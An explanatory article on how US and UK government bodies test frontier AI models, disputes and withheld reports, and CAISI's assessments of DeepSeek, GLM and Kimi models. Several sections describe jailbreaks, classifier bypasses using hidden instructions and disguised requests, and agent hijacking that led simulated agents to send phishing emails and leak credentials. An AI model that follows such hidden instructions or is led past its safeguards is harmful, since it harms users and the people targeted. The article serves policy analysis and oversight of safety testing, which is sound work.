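# Disputes between governments and AI developers over frontier model safety reports

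## How governments test frontier models and where disputes arise

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers, the companies that train and offer them, test them before release. Since 2023 the British and American governments have also run their own bodies to test these models, mainly to learn how much a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon. Companies sometimes dispute the findings. The disputes run from 2024 to late 2026. Some are about reports that a government wrote but withheld, others are about American assessments of Chinese models, and one is about an order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

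### What the tests measure

Misuse potential is how much a model could help a person who wants to cause harm. Developers use safeguards to make misuse harder. They train the model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. The version in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* monitors both requests and answers. Developers can also suspend the accounts of users who repeatedly trigger the filters.

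A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for few requests, perhaps only one wording of one question, while a universal one works for very many. In a plan for its own safeguards, Anthropic is most concerned about jailbreaks that draw out detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. The difference is large in practice because a narrow jailbreak may yield a single answer already found in textbooks, while a universal one gives its user something close to the unprotected model.

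Nobody in the field claims that safeguards always work. Anthropic concedes that no system on the market has perfectly robust defences, and GAO reaches the same conclusion about generative AI in general in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025). When a government tester reports a jailbreak, the developer therefore already expected something like it. The two can still disagree about how hard the jailbreak was to find, how much prohibited output it allowed, and whether that output was useful to a criminal.

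Testers look for jailbreaks and other flaws by red-teaming, which means trying to make a system do what it should not. Sometimes a few specialists do this for weeks with the developer's help, and sometimes a large group does it. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes contests in which participants compete to develop new attacks.

What red-teamers can learn depends on which version of the model they test. Testing the product as sold, with every filter and suspension rule in place, shows what a user could get. In a safeguards-off test, the developer supplies a version with some of the safeguards disabled, and the result shows what the model can do. Governments want the second test because a reassuring result from the product does not show that the model is harmless. The model may refuse questions it could answer, and if somebody later finds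 a universal jailbreak, users could get those answers. But an alarming result with the safeguards off does not show that any customer could have obtained the same output.

The last term is uplift, the help a model gives beyond what the same person could get without it, for example from a search engine. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines it more loosely, as help beyond the person's existing knowledge. That definition makes nearly every model look dangerous, since almost any reference work adds to what a novice already knows.

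### The testing bodies and their powers

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. NIST now sets out the centre's mandate on a page titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's third name. The name is consistent with an executive order of late September 2026. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre's earlier findings appear under the name CAISI.

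Under this mandate the centre can ask developers for access but cannot demand it. It makes voluntary agreements with them and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses the systems of America's adversaries, looks for backdoors in them, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. The centre therefore both measures the dangers of American models and helps the American industry abroad. Chinese developers have an obvious reason to point to this dual role when they dispute its measurements, though the role does not make the measurements wrong.

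OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that NIST's AI safety institute would get access to the companies' major new models before and after release and give the companies feedback on safety. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the institute's successor, CAISI, in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their own agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. A Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal said that CAISI still had no basis in statute.

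CAISI formally reports through NIST to the commerce secretary, but in practice its reporting line has shifted toward the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported in October 2026 a plan for three senior officials of the centre to report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A month later, two former officials described an informal version of this arrangement in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with each other. At that point the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

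That counterpart is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up to inform governments. It grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce and dates its launch to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) records that the government also strengthened the institute's focus on security risks. The institute's findings are not binding, and Raconteur points out that Britain has no general AI statute for them to inform. Like CAISI, the institute needs developers' consent to access unreleased models.

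The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates for Congress rather than the president. It has a legal right to see federal agencies' records, but no general right to inspect an AI company's unreleased models. Its investigators can test a publicly available chatbot by signing up like any other customer, in which case they are testing the product as sold.

Only the EU AI Office can compel developers to cooperate. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. It can require documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from August 2026.

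### A finding from access to publication

In 2025 both institutes found serious flaws in American products, the developers fixed most of the flaws, and everyone published without dispute. The episode is useful because each step is visible: access, testing, a confidential report to the developer, repair or objection, publication, and any use politicians make of the findings.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. It used early access to learn how the system was built, and later red-teamed the released version. The team found two new security flaws, which it at first thought useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then found that combining them with a hijacking attack on the AI agent worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, the combined attack would have let a skilled attacker control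 the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported this to OpenAI at once, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI made the findings public on 12 September 2025 in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*.

UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The work began in May 2025 and continued through both launches that summer, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, model versions without certain refusals, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans accounts. The institute repeatedly attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. This produced more than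 a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product's engineering, others to changes in enforcement or further training of the classifiers. By the end, universal attacks on the full system still existed, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

Anthropic published a similar account the same day, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company had given both institutes early versions of its classifiers and models that ranged from unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences, watching the classifier's scores as they went. They got past the early classifiers with hidden instructions and disguised requests, and Anthropic patched those weaknesses. One universal jailbreak was serious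 enough that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. Anthropic was still using another, produced by the testers' automated system, to guide repairs when it published the account.

The government published its own account last, and it was very short. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), dated 25 September, confirmed that CAISI had identified security issues and referred readers to the two companies' posts for the details. It also presented the work as part of President Trump's AI Action Plan and as protection for American companies. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* instead discussed the work in light of worries that both governments were giving up on AI safety, and took it as a sign that some safety work continued. The article also reported that OpenAI's engineers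 had first thought the flaws unexploitable, but OpenAI's account attributes that mistake to CAISI. A fuller government report would have made CyberScoop's error easy to catch.

Nobody objected, partly because the developers had invited the tests and controlled the first public account of them. At least in the ChatGPT Agent case, OpenAI had also fixed the vulnerability before anyone outside heard of it. Finally, no institute asked to delay a release or had the power to do so. If any of these conditions had been missing, the same technical finding could easily have started a dispute.

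### Five questions on which disputes turn

The system that governments test is often deliberately different from the one people use. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. OpenAI noted in 2025 that UK AISI had seen internal tools and design details and had worked with the banning system switched off. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for them to reach. A company under threat of a government order would make the same objection more forcefully. The objection deserves weight, but it has little bearing on what happens once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, and it does not apply to CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which came from red-teaming the released version.

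Another dispute is whether one successful attack shows that a model fails often. Raconteur reports that UK AISI tested 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and perform illicit tasks, and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model was vulnerable. If each harmful behaviour came from one attempt, only about 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded, which is the number a developer would rather quote. But repeated attempts make a success much more likely. If attempts were independent and each had a 3.4 percent chance, someone who tried *n* times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.966ⁿ, which is about one half after 20 tries and 97 percent after 100. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and the figure pools very different models. Still, it shows why account suspensions matter so much in this dispute. A user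 who is banned after five suspicious requests is less likely to succeed than one who can keep trying all night, even if the model and the classifier are identical. The ChatGPT Agent attack succeeded about 50 percent of the time, but only after specialists had done the harder work of building it.

Even if the tested system was the real one and it failed often, a developer may still ask whether it gave users any uplift over other tools. Most tests do not answer this directly. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, and FedScoop reports that they were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67 percent of the time. The models also answered most of the questions that they had themselves rated as potentially open to harmful use. These results show how accurate the answers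 are and how seldom the models refuse, but not how much better a novice would do with a model than with a search engine and a library. Measuring that requires an uplift study, which tests how access to a model changes what people manage to do. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress for the developers' association, lists such studies among the methods that governments and companies still need, and adds that they should suit the particular threat. This matters because a model that only gathers public facts may save a beginner months without helping an expert.

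Outsiders mostly could not check the evidence behind the 2025 findings. OpenAI gave the 50 percent success rate without the number of attempts behind it, and NIST added no data of its own. There are decent reasons for secrecy. A full description of a jailbreak is a set of instructions, and a published test soon loses its value because developers can train on it. But secrecy also leaves outsiders to rely on the word of one party or the other. Methods also differ from one institute to the next, and Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly objected to the lack of a common standard between the British and American institutes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, told the Associated Press that an AI agent can complete a task, such as booking the right flight, and still make a huge mistake on the way, which only the full record of its steps would reveal. Developers have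 their own worries about disclosure, and Meserole asked Congress for clear rules on when information that companies hand over voluntarily may become public. The request is reasonable, though a testing body that depends on voluntary access will presumably hesitate to publish what developers want kept private.

The remaining question is who decides what happens after testing, and it is not a technical one. CAISI and UK AISI can describe a danger, but their mandates do not let them keep a model off the market. The GAO can report to Congress. For most of this period, developers therefore decided whether to delay, repair or release a model, although an executive order of June 2026 and new laws on audits bear on that. Independent evaluators, who belong to neither the developer nor the government, have less at stake when they assess the evidence, but the Associated Press notes that the big developers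 can limit such firms' access and do without their evaluations. If the White House intervenes, the decision passes to officials who may be motivated by trade, defence or a quarrel with the company, and who need not publish their reasons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence need a public explanation and are not getting one.

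## Government findings that were withheld: NIST in 2024 and CAISI in 2026

The flaws that CAISI and UK AISI found in American products in 2025 became public because the developers described them. On two other occasions, US officials withheld findings. NIST never released a report on an October 2024 red-teaming exercise, and in June 2026, according to press reports, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Neither case was simply a dispute between a government and a company, since the reporting names no developer that asked for findings to be withheld, and in the second case OpenAI was lobbying on CAISI's behalf.

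### The exercise at CAMLIS

NIST launched the ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme in spring 2024. According to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), one of the programme's aims was to close gaps in testing that make it hard to predict how a system will behave in real use. One of its methods was red-teaming, which NIST carried out with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI systems.

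*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers held an online qualifying round in September and October 2024, open to any American resident aged 18 or over, and that 457 people enrolled. The entrants attacked three language models in fairly innocent settings, trying to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide. The organisers then chose the red-teamers for a second, in-person event from the 30 highest scorers.

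That event took place over two days at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 researchers took part, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. That figure may include people other than the top scorers. The targets were Meta's language model Llama, Anote's platform for building AI models, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. The companies had applied to take part and sent representatives.

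The red-teamers split into two teams and tried to make the systems produce forbidden output in six categories of risk. They also judged whether the categories were useful for red-teaming. The categories came from NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guide to generative AI risks such as disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional attachment to a chatbot.

The red teams found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in certain languages other than English. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The teams also reportedly concluded that NIST had defined some of its categories too vaguely to be useful.

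The number 139 is hard to interpret because it counts methods, and neither The Decoder nor Kennedy and colleagues give the number of attempts, how often each method worked, or how serious the results were. A method that made a video avatar say one tasteless sentence could count as much as one that got help with a cyberattack. However, the companies could not easily object that the teams had attacked an artificially weakened system, since Kennedy and colleagues describe the targets as production models. Kennedy and colleagues also argue for recruiting widely, because developers' own red teams are often too uniform to find everything. The Llama result supports this argument, since a team that tested only in English would have missed the weakness.

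### Why NIST did not publish the report

There is good evidence that the report existed and was not released. One of the red-teamers confirmed both points in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short post on a Williams College website, adding that it was January 2025 and that readers could draw their own conclusions. In an earlier post, *Red Teaming 2*, the same person recalled talking at the event with staff from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House science office.

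All the explanations for why NIST withheld the findings come from unnamed sources. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the agency wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One participant suspected that the reason was hostility to anything connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Another theory is that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

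The first two accounts can both be true. Biden was president until 20 January 2025, so if officials withheld the report for fear of the incoming administration, they did so while working for the outgoing one. An agency that already found such studies hard to release would then have had another reason to wait.

The DEI theory has some indirect support. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk framework, and the CAMLIS teams had used a companion to that framework. But the plan also called for the kind of red-teaming the teams had done, so dislike of red-teaming itself is a weak explanation. A shift of attention toward weapons could explain why nobody released the report later in 2025. It explains less well why NIST held the report back in the first place, because a change of priorities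 does not normally prevent an agency from posting a finished document.

WIRED broke the story in August 2025. That October, a paper by Kennedy and colleagues still attributed the CAMLIS event to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although they thanked their colleagues at NIST in the acknowledgements. The paper describes the event's design but leaves out the findings. Only the red-teamers, the four companies and whoever has the report at NIST can still judge those findings.

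### The halt of June 2026

*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, is the main account of the second case. It cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented an executive order that Trump had signed the week before. CAISI continued to test models internally.

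Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed to give security more weight in model evaluations, and some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over the process. Others were annoyed with him because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House did not address the instruction in its reply. A spokeswoman said the entire administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

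OpenAI supported CAISI. It had talked to officials about preserving the centre's power, and it called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities in a policy blueprint published around the time of the order. The Journal does not report that OpenAI objected specifically to the halt on publication. The company may have cared more about who would test its models. Analysts told the paper that national-security officials could judge a model risky and slow its release. For a developer, a civilian body it has worked with since 2024 is probably the safer choice. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, worried instead that overzealous testing could hold back innovation no matter who ran it.

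The centre was already in some disorder by then. In April the White House had forced out the centre's director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns was a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with that company. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported on 21 July that Fall had resigned and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would be acting head. The evidence that the White House forced Burns out is much stronger than the evidence that it forced Fall out.

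A senior Commerce official told The Information, according to an October report by CNA, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios of the White House science office to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI, with Lutnick's consent, when he told it to stop publishing.

The administration also took down CAISI's announcement of its May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Fall had said the agreements would help the centre "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment", Insurance Journal reported. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, White House officials told CAISI to remove the announcement while the order was being completed. The announcement was missing from NIST's list of the centre's news by 4 June. It was still missing in late November, months after Trump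 had signed the order, so the order's completion cannot fully explain its absence. The removal does not show that the agreements lapsed.

Representative Ro Khanna asked about all of these events in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published. The committee deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Khanna is its senior Democrat. He wanted answers to four questions by 1 September:

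- What justified the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the testing agreements from the website, and the block on publishing assessments?
- How did the department respond to the security problems that testers had found in Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, and how would it prevent similar incidents with later ones?
- How would it measure and reduce the risks of advanced Chinese models while CAISI had no permanent director?
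- Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda, disinformation and censorship?

Khanna's letter adds little evidence about the halt, because he took his account of it from press reports, including the Journal's. The letter is also inconsistent about Fall, who "resigned" in the body and was "ousted" in the first question. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models follow the party's talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna's more original complaint was that CAISI had left such findings out of its latest evaluations. The phrase "as appropriate" lets the department withhold findings, but a White House that wants to warn the world about Chinese AI has no obvious reason to do so.

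Khanna's party was in the minority when he wrote, so he could ask for answers but not compel them. After the November elections, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the new Democratic majorities would investigate the big technology companies. Those majorities could also demand documents from the Commerce Department.

### What CAISI has published since

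The halt no longer applies to Chinese models, if it ever did. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, less than two months after the reported instruction. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June and 14 August.

It is harder to establish whether the ban still covers American models, because CAISI's list of publications would look the same if the ban had ended altogether. None of the assessments listed since June is of an American model, but reports on American models had already stopped appearing before June. The American and British institutes' reports on their joint pre-deployment tests date from the Biden administration. After that, the nearest thing to a public finding on American products was a short notice in September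 2025 that referred readers to the blogs of OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek, in 2025 and again in spring 2026, were of Chinese systems.

In a small sign of continued reticence, the joint report did not name the leading American models it compared with Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for those models. An American developer could not identify its own score from that average, and so could not dispute it.

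The Associated Press reported, in an article ABC News carried on 8 November, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That may well be true of the weeks before the article, but not of the whole period since June, in which the centre published the three assessments. By late November NIST had also posted the centre's guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing models. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre, so the formal status of the June instruction is unknown. In practice the centre publishes technical assessments of Chinese models and some general guidance, and the public learns what the centre finds about American models only from the developers, if at all.

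Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources who said CAISI was continuing to test frontier models as before. Transformer also reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline in June. If so, the government had its own technical findings on the model before its most drastic intervention, but outsiders had no CAISI report to check the decision against.

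### Whether the secrecy was justified

NIST could have cut the descriptions of the teams' attacks from the CAMLIS report and published the rest. That would have addressed the most obvious reason to withhold a report on jailbreaks, which is that it could help attackers. The teams' view that some of NIST's risk categories were too vague would not help an attacker, and it would have been useful to every company that relies on the guide. Scale AI took a similar approach with DualChem, its chemistry test. FedScoop reported that the company told the public how well the models had done but withheld the questions.

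What CAISI has published since June also fits poorly with the explanation that findings were withheld because releasing them would be dangerous. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them without the developer. If a tester finds that such a model will help with a cyberattack, the developer cannot recall the copies already in circulation. An American company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a flaw before the report appears, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. If danger had determined what was published, CAISI would probably have been more cautious about the Chinese models than about the American ones.

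Commercial confidentiality explains the pattern better. CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model without owing its developer any confidentiality. To test an unreleased American model properly, it needs commercially sensitive material, such as the safeguard prototypes and internal policies that OpenAI gave UK AISI in 2025. No company would hand those over if they might appear in a public report. That is a reason to leave trade secrets out of a report, but a success rate or a description of the harm is seldom a trade secret. Transformer found that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI but none from CAISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found none or someone chose not to mention them.

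The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is stronger in the United States than it would be in a country with compulsory testing, because an American developer that expects an embarrassing government report can hand over its model late, restrict what the testers see, or decline to take part. If publication led to worse access, the government would know less. But developers regularly include British findings in their own documents and keep inviting the British testers back. Those documents are a compromise, because the company being tested decides what goes into them and how to word it.

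The Associated Press draws a comparison with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. The public has a similar interest in AI test results, but a published crash test does not help anyone cause a crash, whereas a detailed account of an AI test could help someone misuse the model. The comparison would therefore support publishing what happened and how severe it was, but not the method.

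Insiders gave reasons other than these three. WIRED's sources cited politics, and the Journal's sources cited an executive order and a struggle for control. Officials may have had better reasons but have not made them public, so one cannot give officials much credit for those reasons.

Developers are among those harmed when governments withhold findings. The press named products from Meta and the other CAMLIS companies alongside a list of failures, and the companies had no official report to cite for context or for the failures' severity. Secrecy also limits what developers know about one another. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to comparable standards. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, which it says put it at a real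 competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has an interest in seeing its rivals held to the same rules, but the problem is real, and government reports on every major developer's models, using the same methods, would help solve it.

When findings are withheld, everyone else mainly loses the ability to catch mistakes and interference. Some critics told the Associated Press that, with the centre's staff now answering informally to the White House, officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. Former staff and rival testers can compare a softened report with their own results only if it is published.

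A sensible rule would require CAISI to publish, within a fixed time after a model's release, which version it tested, how many attack attempts it made, how often they succeeded and whether the developer had fixed the problem. The report would leave out the working attack. Much of this would require no new technical work, but it would need the agreement of developers, who can withdraw their cooperation, and of the White House officials who reportedly stopped the reports in June.

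## CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models

Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published six assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). The last three came after the White House had reportedly told it to stop publishing. The developers had no part in the tests. CAISI could usually download the open-weight models, so a developer could not refuse access, fix a flaw before publication or negotiate the wording. The reports were also meant to measure how far China trails the United States, unlike the 2025 tests of American products.

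### DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025 because it performed well and cost little to train. Within days, security firms were testing its safeguards. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reported that researchers at Palo Alto Networks used basic jailbreaks to get phishing emails and malware from R1. Another firm, Enkrypt AI, got harmful content in 45 percent of its tests.

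The American government may have had its own results just as early. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the centre tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because the department's leaders were indecisive. This is the recollection of one person, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, not Commerce, and who wants CAISI to test more and publish faster. The account is consistent with the date of CAISI's report covering R1, which came out on 30 September 2025, about eight months after the model. The report must include later work as well, since it compares R1 with GPT-5, which did not exist in January.

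NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises that report, in which CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks.

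The DeepSeek and American models differed more in the misuse tests. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or code repository that an AI agent will read. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow the hidden instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

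NIST's announcement gives the ratio of 12 without the two rates behind it. DeepSeek's rate could have been anywhere from a few percent to nearly 100 percent, which means the American rate can't have been much above 8 percent. According to the former State Department official, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. These figures measure how willing the models were to comply, not how much their help would increase a user's ability to cause harm.

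CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In December it published a shorter evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points when testers asked in Chinese and 7 percent when they asked in English.

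### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested when it published its evaluation in May 2026. CAISI estimated that the model was about 8 months behind the American frontier, and on CAISI's benchmarks it performed like GPT-5. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was roughly level with the newer Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implied a lag of about 2 months. CAISI's evaluation included no tests of safeguards.

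V4 Pro's results varied widely by subject, as a selection of CAISI's scores shows:

| Benchmark | Task | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
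| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

To combine such uneven results, CAISI uses item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people. The theory estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. The chance that a model solves a task is

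P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which a is the same for every task. It fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The lag is then the time since an American model first had about the same ability.

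CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

V4 Pro's score has a small margin of error, 28 points either way. If the American frontier rose those 460 points in eight months, it gained nearly 60 a month, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. But the margin doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks, which can move the estimate much further.

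For example, suppose American companies release leading models in January, May and September, with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 in both mathematics and hacking. Every task has b = 0 and a = 1, so the three models solve 50, 73 and 88 percent of the tasks. In September, a Chinese company releases a model that is as good as the May model at mathematics, solving 73 percent of the tasks, but only as good as the January model at hacking, solving 50 percent.

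If three quarters of the test is mathematics, the Chinese model solves 0.75 × 73 + 0.25 × 50, or about 67 percent. Solving the formula for θ gives ln(0.67/0.33), or about 0.7. The American frontier gains one unit every four months, so it reached 0.7 about three months after January, and the Chinese model is about five months behind. Other mixes give other lags:

| Share of mathematics in the test | Tasks solved | Estimated θ | Estimated lag |
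|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 1.0 | 4 months |
| 75% | 67% | 0.7 | 5 months |
| 50% | 62% | 0.5 | 6 months |
| 25% | 56% | 0.2 | 7 months |
| 0% | 50% | 0.0 | 8 months |

The model is the same in every row and every calculation is correct, but the estimate changes because the formula gives each model one ability and the invented model has two. If one ability determined performance on every task, the mix of tasks would not matter, since harder tasks would get a higher *b*. Letting *a* vary would give more weight to the tasks that separate models best, but it would still represent two abilities as one.

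Evaluators can check for this problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that a model which fails easy items but passes much harder ones has a surprising response pattern, even if its total score is ordinary. In work for NIST on benchmark statistics, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that explicit statistical models also give evaluators useful estimates of each item's difficulty. If outsiders had CAISI's estimates for every task, they could see which tasks produce the eight-month gap. Even without them, the table of V4 Pro's scores suggests that a suite mostly of mathematics would have given a result close to DeepSeek's own claim.

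### GLM-5.2 and a shorter lag

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight system in the world when Z.ai released it in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 (December 2025), and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6 (February 2026), so it lagged those models by about six months overall and four months in cyber.

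Chinese progress probably explains some of the change in the estimated lag from eight months to six, but CAISI had also changed the test. The July suite had no abstract reasoning benchmark, whereas in May that subject had made up a fifth of the weight and V4 Pro had done poorly on it. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that the lag depended on the test, even for cyber skills alone. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks, so the institute gave a range of 4 to 7 months.

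GLM-5.2 also did much better on security than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, chose the best one for each situation, and never hijacked the model. An automated system that generated new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones.

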